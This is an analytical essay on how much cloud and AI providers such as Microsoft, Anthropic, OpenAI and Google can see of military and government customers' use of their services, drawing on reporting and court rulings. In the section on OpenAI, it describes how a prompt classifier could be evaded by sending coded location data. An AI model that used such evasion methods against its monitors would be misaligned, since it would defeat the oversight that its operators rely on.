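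A search of this kind can't establish what people said in the recordings or what happened to them afterwards. Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Microsoft's published findings neither confirm nor reject this. Their wording is consistent with the limits of the method, but it doesn't make clear which elements the company confirmed. EFF criticizes Microsoft in *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) for not yet disclosing the full scope of its findings or exactly which services it suspended.

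Microsoft therefore acted without proving what was in the files. It told the ministry of its decision and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This is a sensible approach when a provider has promised not to read a customer's content, because the customer can open the files and the provider doesn't have to. Microsoft has not published any answer from the ministry. According to press reports at the time, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

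After the August article appeared, the army's spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping the army store or process data, and never had. Taken literally, this conflicts with Microsoft's statement that it sells the ministry cloud services and translation, among other things, and with the storage records the investigators found. Perhaps the army meant that Microsoft's employees did not handle the data themselves. A provider that relied only on the army's answer would have closed its inquiry.

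### Could Microsoft have found this earlier?

If the evidence was in Microsoft's own records in September, it seems the company could have found it in May, or even years before. Most of the records are old enough. The document about daily contact describes work in 2022, and the revenue estimate dates from 2023. Unless the army uploaded most of the 11,500 terabytes between May and July 2025, a large part was already in the Netherlands during the first review. The reporters worked partly from internal Microsoft documents, so the company can't say that the information existed only outside it. Its promise to leave customer content alone didn't prevent it from finding the evidence either, since Microsoft kept that promise during the second review and still found some.

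Microsoft has given two answers to this. In August it said that the new article contained "additional and precise allegations" that the earlier review had not addressed. Precise allegations do help an investigator. Looking for phone recordings that one unit keeps in one country is a much smaller job than looking for any misuse of any product by dozens of army units, and a specific suspicion makes ambiguous evidence more convincing. But Unit 8200 is an interception agency, its commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, and the company expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from it. A reviewer with time to examine only one Israeli unit in the spring of 2025 would have had good reason to choose this one.

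Microsoft's other answer is more persuasive. Smith wrote that the *Guardian* had sources outside the company with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An intelligence officer can say that the files are phone calls and that the people on them are ordinary civilians, which a storage bill doesn't show. In May, a careful reviewer might have found a very large account and some vague emails about a security project, and honestly judged them inconclusive.

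Yet Microsoft itself had metered the Dutch storage and the AI services, the two pieces of evidence that Smith chose to mention. The company seems to have learned from the outside sources what its own figures meant. It could have sought an explanation in May by asking the ministry what the unit was storing and why it needed so much space. The ministry might have refused to answer or given a misleading answer, but a refusal would have been a reason to investigate further.

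Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that Microsoft had "ample reason" for closer checks well before the August article, because human rights groups, the United Nations and journalists had been reporting for years on the surveillance of Palestinians and technology companies' possible role in it. The argument is mainly about what Microsoft should have done, but it also weakens the company's first answer, because anyone who had read those reports would have known what to look for in an Israeli interception unit's accounts, even without a precise allegation.

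Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes the different results to pressure rather than evidence. In its account, Microsoft tried to make do with a preliminary review and commissioned a deeper one only when the *Guardian*'s investigation and the protests forced it to. This is compatible with everything Microsoft has said. A company that profits from a customer has little reason to look hard for violations until not looking would do the company more harm.

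It seems very likely that Microsoft could have found the storage and the AI use sooner. It is much less certain that it could have recognised them as a violation without the reporters' sources. A list of the records each review searched would help greatly to settle this, but Microsoft has not published one. If the May reviewers read the same invoices and emails as the later reviewers, the August allegations must have changed how the company interpreted them. If the May reviewers never opened the unit's account history, Microsoft reported "no evidence" without having checked an obvious source.

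### Departures at the Israeli subsidiary

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would step down at the end of the month. According to The National (2026), the announcement praised the subsidiary's growth under his management. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he was leaving after global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Several weeks earlier, investigators had travelled to Israel to examine the sales department that served the ministry. They also questioned Haimovich about a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the running of the Israeli office.

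Globes also reported that Microsoft then examined other army units and found patterns of use that it considers violations. If so, the services Microsoft disabled in September 2025 were only part of the problem, and its own sales staff had some of the information it needed.

The evidence for this is second-hand. Globes cites a source in the software market who knows the affair, and Microsoft declined to comment beyond its announcement, which gives no such reason. Haimovich had held the post for four years, so he took over in about 2022, after Sariel's meeting with Nadella. He can't have been responsible for how the project began, whatever he learned about it later. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former Microsoft employees, accused the company of trying to hide its own actions. EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that managers can lose their jobs for breaking the company's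 human rights commitments, but objected that the public has to infer the connection.

### Five changes

In June 2026 Microsoft published its final summary. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. The firm had also suggested improvements at Microsoft's request, and Microsoft announced five steps based on those suggestions and its own ideas.

Microsoft is improving the reviews it carries out before signing national-security contracts and re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It will periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and how it applies them when a project grows or political circumstances change. As part of this, its human rights team is reconsidering what should trigger extra checks and how concerns reach the right people. Employees will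 get more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and when to raise a question. A new channel called Trusted Technology Review also lets them report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use the company's technology.

These steps concern what employees ask, what they learn and whom they tell, and none of them involves new monitoring of customers' activity. That makes sense if the company's main problem in 2025 was that information had not reached the people who needed it, but Microsoft has not said so. The summary contains no explanation of why the first review missed what the second one found, and no finding on whether anyone in Israel withheld information.

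The step on clearances suggests that Microsoft sees a problem with them. The company says that employees need to understand how to work within the requirements, and that it will keep obeying every country's clearance laws. Guidance can help employees who wrongly believe that a clearance forbids any conversation with head office, but it can't help those who are legally forbidden to speak, and the new reporting channel would be of little use to them either.

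The review of triggers could matter more, because a project can change a lot after a company approves it. Microsoft says its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity, and a pre-contract review might reasonably have approved a security test. By 2023 the company knew that the unit hoped to store ten times as much data. Microsoft already meters storage for billing, so it could easily build a trigger for growth on that scale in an intelligence agency's account. It has not said whether metered use will count as a trigger.

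In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal that called on the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National.

### US immigration enforcement

Microsoft faced a similar question about its own government in February 2026. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a *Guardian* article based on leaked documents about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE more than tripled the data it kept in Azure in the six months to January 2026. CE Report's *Microsoft employees voice ethical concerns over ICE contracts* puts the January total at around 1,400 terabytes, about an eighth of the Israeli figure. The agency used general-purpose storage for raw files, along with AI tools that can analyse images and video and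 translate text.

This resembles the evidence Microsoft said it had found about the Israeli ministry's use of storage and AI services. But the leaked files do not specify what kinds of data ICE was storing, and the published accounts cite no insider who explains it. ICE's budget and workforce were growing quickly at the time, and new staff produce more email, documents and case files. The tripled storage is a reason to ask what the agency is keeping, but it is weak evidence of mass surveillance.

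Microsoft said that it supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools through partners, that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and that "we do not believe ICE is engaged in such activity". It did not say that it lacked visibility, but it also did not give a basis for its belief. It may have searched its records, accepted the agency's word, or known of nothing to the contrary. Selling through partners makes a records search harder, because a partner may hold some of the documents that explain what the tools were for.

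The answer also depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Suppose ICE searched records on millions of residents to find a few thousand people it wanted to deport. Some lawyers would call that mass surveillance and others would call it ordinary law enforcement, even if they had all seen every file. Microsoft seemed to recognise this difficulty when it called on Congress, the executive branch and the courts to draw "clear legal lines" for law enforcement's use of new technology. ICE would not discuss particular tools, but said that it uses various forms of technology to help arrest criminals.

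### The Al Munasseq permit app

In December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum in the Netherlands and the international Ekō, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over an app called Al Munasseq. Palestinians use the app to apply to the Israeli authorities for permits to work, travel or get medical care. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that applicants submit biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs. Permit holders must also send a selfie, with their location switched on, to prove they have returned.

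The rights groups' evidence includes technical logs from whistleblowers' records. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports the groups' claim that these logs show Microsoft's servers in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, processing the app's monitoring, security and authentication functions. Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records independently. Its technologist, Nimrod Adam, said they consistently show Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands handling requests that refer to a range of these functions.

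Function names are metadata. They can suggest what a system does without revealing anything about the people in it. They can also mislead, because "monitoring" in software often means checking that the servers are running properly, so a function with that name may not track people. If the groups have described the logs correctly, the logs are good evidence that parts of the app run on Microsoft's machines, and weaker evidence of what the army does with people's locations. The groups cite a technical review that found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, and they describe this as a capability rather than proven use.

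Microsoft told Anadolu Agency that all customers must comply with its terms and that it does not monitor their workloads "for data protection reasons". The company is describing a choice not to monitor. The groups describe the leaked material as internal Microsoft records, so the company apparently has at least some information about which functions its servers perform for the app.

Microsoft would also need much less inside information about Al Munasseq than it did about Unit 8200's archive. The unit kept its archive secret, whereas Al Munasseq is an app that Palestinians install on their own phones, and the defence ministry body that runs it has publicly explained its purpose. That body told Politico that the app improves and streamlines services for Palestinian residents, that using it is "entirely voluntary", and that every service is available in other ways. The campaigners say that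 Palestinians have to use it. Microsoft could look into this disagreement by reading the permit rules, talking to applicants and testing the app on a phone, all without breaking its promise not to monitor workloads.

Microsoft also said that it takes the allegations seriously and will investigate. It can start by linking the app to a customer account, as it linked subscriptions to a unit in 2025. It would then have to decide whether an army's permit system for a population under occupation counts as mass surveillance of civilians, which it cannot determine from server logs.

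## What AI companies say they can see on US military networks

Microsoft could investigate the Israeli army's use of its services partly because the army kept its data on Microsoft's machines. Companies that sell AI models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) often lack that advantage, because the most sensitive work happens on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic told the courts that it could not see what the Pentagon did with its models there. OpenAI announced that it would be able to check for itself how the Pentagon used its models. Google did not say what it could see, but hundreds of its employees warned that misuse could happen without the company knowing. These accounts could all be right, because the three companies supply their models in different ways.

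### The question about the Venezuela raid

In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on classified networks through a contractor, Palantir, whose platform was approved for information up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model to run inside classified systems. Palantir integrates the model, which runs on a cloud company's machines, so Anthropic operates neither the program that analysts use nor the computers behind it.

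On 3 January 2026 US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic would have had little need to ask if it could look up the answer, so the question is good evidence that it could not see the military's use of its model. But it could still try to find out by asking Palantir, which had built the system and was much more likely to know.

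The question alarmed the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. One of his reasons for treating the company as a security risk was that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He did not name the operation, but he later said under oath that he meant a remark by an Anthropic executive to a supplier of Pentagon software, an account that fits the raid.

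Anthropic denies that it meant to signal disapproval. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's records to show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

A provider can usually learn what the work is for most easily by asking the customer or its contractor. In this case, a single question helped turn the customer against the provider, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask. A supplier that never asks can truthfully keep saying it doesn't know.

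### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic since the autumn to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but refused to drop those two.

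Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained why. The US government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He also considered today's models too unreliable to select targets by themselves. He added that "to our knowledge" the two prohibitions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He would probably have needed that qualifier if Anthropic could not see what the military was doing.

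Pentagon officials objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic would then have learned about some very sensitive plans, but only those officials chose to call about.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon applied the label on 3 March under two separate laws. The formal letter was narrower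 than Hegseth's ban, and Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

Michael kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### What Anthropic said under oath

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under one of the two laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The lawsuits produced the most detailed public evidence so far on what an AI company can see inside a classified network. Most of it comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

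According to Ramasamy, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The model stays as it was on delivery, and Anthropic can update it only by training and supplying a new one. Before each new model goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests and cannot see the prompts that military users send afterwards.

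Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, has a monitoring program that records a risk score for prompts. But Anthropic can't read the scores, and the program can't block anything. The ban on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare is therefore "purely contractual", in Lin's words.

Anthropic had a strong interest in appearing powerless because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the Pentagon controls the networks, so it could check what Ramasamy said, and it had good reason to contradict him. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and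 that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would "poison" a future model before delivering it. Ramasamy's statement is probably true, since the Pentagon could check it and stopped disputing it.

This evidence is stronger on control than on visibility. Lin wrote that Anthropic has no "direct" view of how the Pentagon uses Claude, which doesn't rule out an indirect one. Ramasamy also said that government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance, so Anthropic was getting some information from them. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million to help build AI into the Pentagon's work. Staff can't do that job well without learning what some of the work is. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not examine what they had learned, because the outcome of the case didn't depend on it.

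An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, shows how an AI company can learn what a government customer is doing. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic became aware of the problem and worked with its partners to fix it. People complain when a model refuses to do their work, and to complain they have to describe the work. A unit that was successfully using Claude for a prohibited purpose would have no reason to contact Anthropic.

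Even if Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, some record of that use may exist. Claude Gov's risk scores stay inside the network, where the Pentagon or a contractor can presumably read them. An inspector with the right clearance might start with those scores.

### The two rulings

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and she saw no basis for expecting Anthropic to do that. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

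On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority reached a different answer because it read that law as requiring no hostile motive, so the label depended on what Anthropic does and not on why. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied on the facts that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

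Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Another judge, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box". In other words, the Pentagon can't fully predict what Claude will do. Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon does with the model.

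Lin's ruling remained in force after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects them to agree to a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

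The appeals court's concern about refusals is consistent with Ramasamy's evidence, because Anthropic can train a model to decline certain tasks, deliver it, and never learn how often it declined them. The company therefore has some influence over how the Pentagon uses Claude through training before delivery, but it can't easily tell how well that training works.

### The Minab school strike

US operations in Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The phase-out had barely started, so the military still had the model. That day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news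 organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Pentagon opened an investigation but did not publicly accept responsibility.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, uses the Maven Smart System. Maven began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video with AI. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir later took over. Maven now uses Claude along with other AI tools. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, write that these tools help generate "points of interest", support decisions and speed up the work. The Next Web goes further, saying the tools generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. Neither account connects Claude to the choice of the school.

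In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike. He answered that Anthropic had no access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies.

The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile. If Amodei doesn't know how the military used Claude, he can't know whether a human made the final decision. Yet he apparently claimed to know this, the point that mattered most to Anthropic's defence.

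But people can often tell that a rule was followed without seeing what happened. If a car has no self-driving mode, its manufacturer can say after a crash that a person was driving, even if it knows nothing about the journey. Amodei may similarly have drawn his conclusion from the contract and the system's design, without needing the logs. Anthropic's terms prohibit lethal autonomous warfare. Reporters describe Maven as producing suggestions for military staff, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military has said humans make the final calls. Amodei also said only that he *thought* the principle was obeyed, which fits a conclusion reached this way.

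This reply is reasonable but supports a fairly weak claim. Palantir built Maven, much as a car manufacturer designs a car, but the military decides how to use it. The contract is evidence of what the Pentagon agreed to, but it doesn't show what its officers did that day. Even if a person approved the strike, neither the contract nor the design can show whether that person checked what the building was or simply accepted the software's proposal.

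Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets before the war. But the pace still raises the question of how well people reviewed the targets. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, worried that officers would use the time AI saves them to make more decisions instead of better ones. Records of who reviewed each target, and for how long, would help in judging the quality of the review, but they are presumably on networks that Anthropic can't reach.

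Amodei needed even less knowledge to say that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because those policies prohibit so little. If an officer approved a strike on a school by mistake, the strike would be neither autonomous warfare nor surveillance of Americans, whatever Claude had contributed. A reader could easily mistake Amodei's answer for the result of an inquiry. It would have been clearer to say that the contract requires a human decision, that the military says humans make those decisions, and that Anthropic cannot check whether they do.

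Anthropic could still have asked Palantir or the Pentagon about the strike afterwards, but Manson and Chang do not report whether it did. It may not have expected much of an answer, because it was suing the Pentagon at the time and its question about Venezuela had gone badly. Palantir, which is better placed to know, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). How reliable that statement is depends on which records Palantir examined. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

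### OpenAI's promise to verify

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on the day of the Minab strike, describes a very different arrangement for classified work. OpenAI has three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions about people, as in a "social credit" system. The company provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and checks around them, and has employees with security clearances working with the government. According to OpenAI, this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers.

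Each company's account suits its situation. Anthropic had to show a court that it couldn't interfere with military operations. OpenAI needed to show that it would be able to detect misuse, because it had just accepted the kind of contract Anthropic refused and was facing employee protests and a customer boycott. Anthropic made its claims under oath, against an opponent who could check them, whereas OpenAI's appeared in a company announcement, written in the future tense before it had any results to report.

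It is technically plausible, though, because OpenAI's software can read every prompt and answer if it runs where the Pentagon's requests arrive. Claude Gov also scores prompts, so the main difference may be who gets the results and whether the software can block a request. OpenAI doesn't explain whether alerts leave the classified network, whether its cleared employees may read the prompts that triggered them, or whom those employees may tell. If the rules resemble those for Google's Classified Team in Israel, the people who learn of a violation might be unable to report it to their own managers.

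A classifier can assess only the information it receives. If an analyst asked the model to read the social media posts of everyone in a named American city and list the people who criticise the government, a good classifier would probably catch it, because the request itself contains the place, the people and the aim. It would probably also catch a request to write software that fires at whatever a camera recognises. If it keeps a history, it might detect thousands of similar requests that look harmless individually.

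Now suppose the analyst sends a table with codes in place of phone numbers and locations, and asks which phones are often in the same place at the same time. The request would look the same whether the phones belonged to a militia abroad or a protest movement in Ohio. With real coordinates, the classifier could detect that the phones were in Ohio, but it couldn't determine whether a court had approved the surveillance of a suspected spy ring there.

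After criticism of the first version of their contract, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March that bars the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This rule is hard to apply with a classifier, which would need information about the nationality of the people in the data, where the Pentagon got the data, and what the analyst intended. Analysts don't have to include any of this in their prompts.

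The rule on weapons has similar gaps. Under the published clause, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If an officer asks the model to rank twenty sites by military value, the classifier can process the sites and the ranking, but it can't detect whether a commander will study the list for a day or another program will send the first entry straight to a weapon. It also might not detect an error like the one that press reports suggest occurred at Minab. If a database still listed a school as a military building, the request would look like ordinary military planning.

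OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. The argument has some merit. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current large language models are too big and slow to put in something like a drone. But a model on a server could choose a target before launch, so keeping the model off the weapon doesn't guarantee that a person makes the choice.

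The 2 March update also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI could check this limit more easily, because it would need to know only which office each account belonged to. But an office with permission could process data that the NSA had collected, and the account name wouldn't reveal it.

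OpenAI's cleared employees could supply some of the missing context. An engineer who helps a unit build a tool will usually learn what it is for, and could recognise a suspicious request that a classifier would miss. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's approach. But the company doesn't say how many such employees there are or how much of the work they see, and "in the loop" could mean anything from reviewing alerts every day to attending an occasional meeting. OpenAI could fairly say that it can detect some violations, but its description of the system doesn't justify its claim to be "confident that this cannot happen".

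OpenAI's contract lets it end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms, so it could act on a violation if it detected one. The strength of those terms is less certain. OpenAI has published only some of the contract's clauses, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that other parts might undermine them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The changes of 2 March concern what the Pentagon may do and which agencies may use the service, but add nothing about how OpenAI would check compliance.

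### Google's agreement and the employees' letter

On 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a clause that denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The news site The Information first reported the deal. The public knows its terms from press reports because Google did not publish them with its announcement, whereas OpenAI had published some of the terms of its own deal.

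The agreement also has a clause on surveillance and weapons. In the wording quoted by The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack proper human control are purposes for which the system is "not intended" and "should not be used". Lawyers who spoke to Nolan read this as a statement of intent that doesn't bind the Pentagon. Bullock thought that OpenAI's published terms, unlike Google's, seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance.

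More than 580 people had signed the letter when Google signed the agreement, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A week later, the letter had about 1,000 signatures. The signatories argued that Google could avoid being connected with harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. Otherwise, they said, such uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

They were largely right about power, because Google gave up any veto over lawful decisions and the Pentagon would normally be the first to judge what is lawful. Google could presumably still object to an unlawful use, but only if it found out about it.

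Google hasn't disclosed enough to tell whether it would find out how the military uses its models. The Next Web states that Google cannot see queries, outputs or decisions because the networks are air-gapped, which may be true of Google's headquarters. But Google's spokesperson said the arrangement includes access to its models "on Google infrastructure", and if cleared Google employees run those machines, they may be able to see at least how much the military uses the models. Google has neither claimed to verify anything, as OpenAI has, nor denied that it can see anything, as Anthropic has. Its statement repeats that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but does not explain how Google would know if someone used it in those ways.

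The agreement may also weaken whatever monitoring there is. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. A filter that blocks a prompt can also record that someone sent it, so removing the filter may remove the record. But the Pentagon has to ask Google to change the settings. If officials wanted Gemini to stop refusing questions about which buildings to bomb, Google would learn a good deal about their intentions from the request. Google could keep and study such requests without seeing any prompts.

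Google knows much more when it builds a product for a particular military purpose. Until February it was competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop voice commands for drone swarms. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to company records that Bloomberg saw, although it told the government that it lacked resources. The reviewers could judge that project because they knew its purpose from the description. They can't judge general access to Gemini in the same way, because the military may use it for anything from translating documents to choosing targets.

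xAI had already accepted similar terms, and by May so had Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Nolan. Inside Google, the DeepMind researcher said, many employees still didn't know that the company had signed. Management had circulated a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that didn't explicitly mention the agreement. An engineer who doesn't know that the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks is unlikely to recognise a strange support request as a sign of misuse, or to report it.

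## When not knowing is a defence in law

Google's employees warned that the military might misuse Gemini without the company's knowledge. If it did, Google's ignorance would be a complete defence under laws that cover only suppliers that meant to help with a crime. It would be a poor defence under laws that also cover suppliers that knew about the crime, or that thought it very likely and avoided finding out. The UN's standard for business is the strictest, because companies are expected to check for misuse, but no court enforces it directly.

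### Wilful blindness

In the leading modern American case on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha, owned by Global-Tech, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and sold its version to American companies. Pentalpha had bought the original in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he missed SEB's patent.

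The U.S. Supreme Court set two conditions for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true, and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Pentalpha met both. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk" (Arner, 2011, *Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A. Decision*). Wilful blindness is therefore distinct from recklessness, where someone knows of a serious risk and carries on anyway, and from negligence, where someone should have known of the risk but didn't.

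The warning about the West Bank that Google's staff wrote in 2021 shows awareness of a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to wilful blindness. To prove wilful blindness, a plaintiff would need evidence that someone at Google believed abuse was probably happening and then deliberately avoided confirming it. Google did choose to sign a contract that limits what it can see, but it could answer that Israel had made the terms non-negotiable and that it accepted them to win the business. Customer-managed keys are also weak evidence, because banks want them too. An email telling an engineer to stop asking what was in a ministry's audio files would be much stronger evidence.

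According to a single anonymous source, Microsoft's Israeli executives could guess what Unit 8200 was storing but were not meant to learn it. If this is true, their situation comes closer to meeting both conditions.

### Whose knowledge counts

US courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. A support engineer's knowledge may therefore count as the company's even if the engineer told nobody. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes an exception for facts that an employee has a duty to someone else to keep from the employer. If members of Google's Classified Team owe Israel such a duty, a court might not attribute their knowledge to Google. A plaintiff would probably reply that Google accepted the arrangement to stay ignorant, and would then have to prove wilful blindness.

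French criminal law holds a company responsible for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so an ordinary engineer's knowledge would matter less unless it reached them.

### Selling the same service to everyone

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, in an attack that Islamic State claimed. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US law that allows suits against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance," such an attack. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms and had done too little to stop it.

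In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the tech companies, defining aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the companies were not liable merely because Islamic State used their platforms and they did little to prevent it. They had let almost anyone open an account and had treated the group like everyone else, much as a telephone company does. But the court left open the possibility that a supplier could still be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way.

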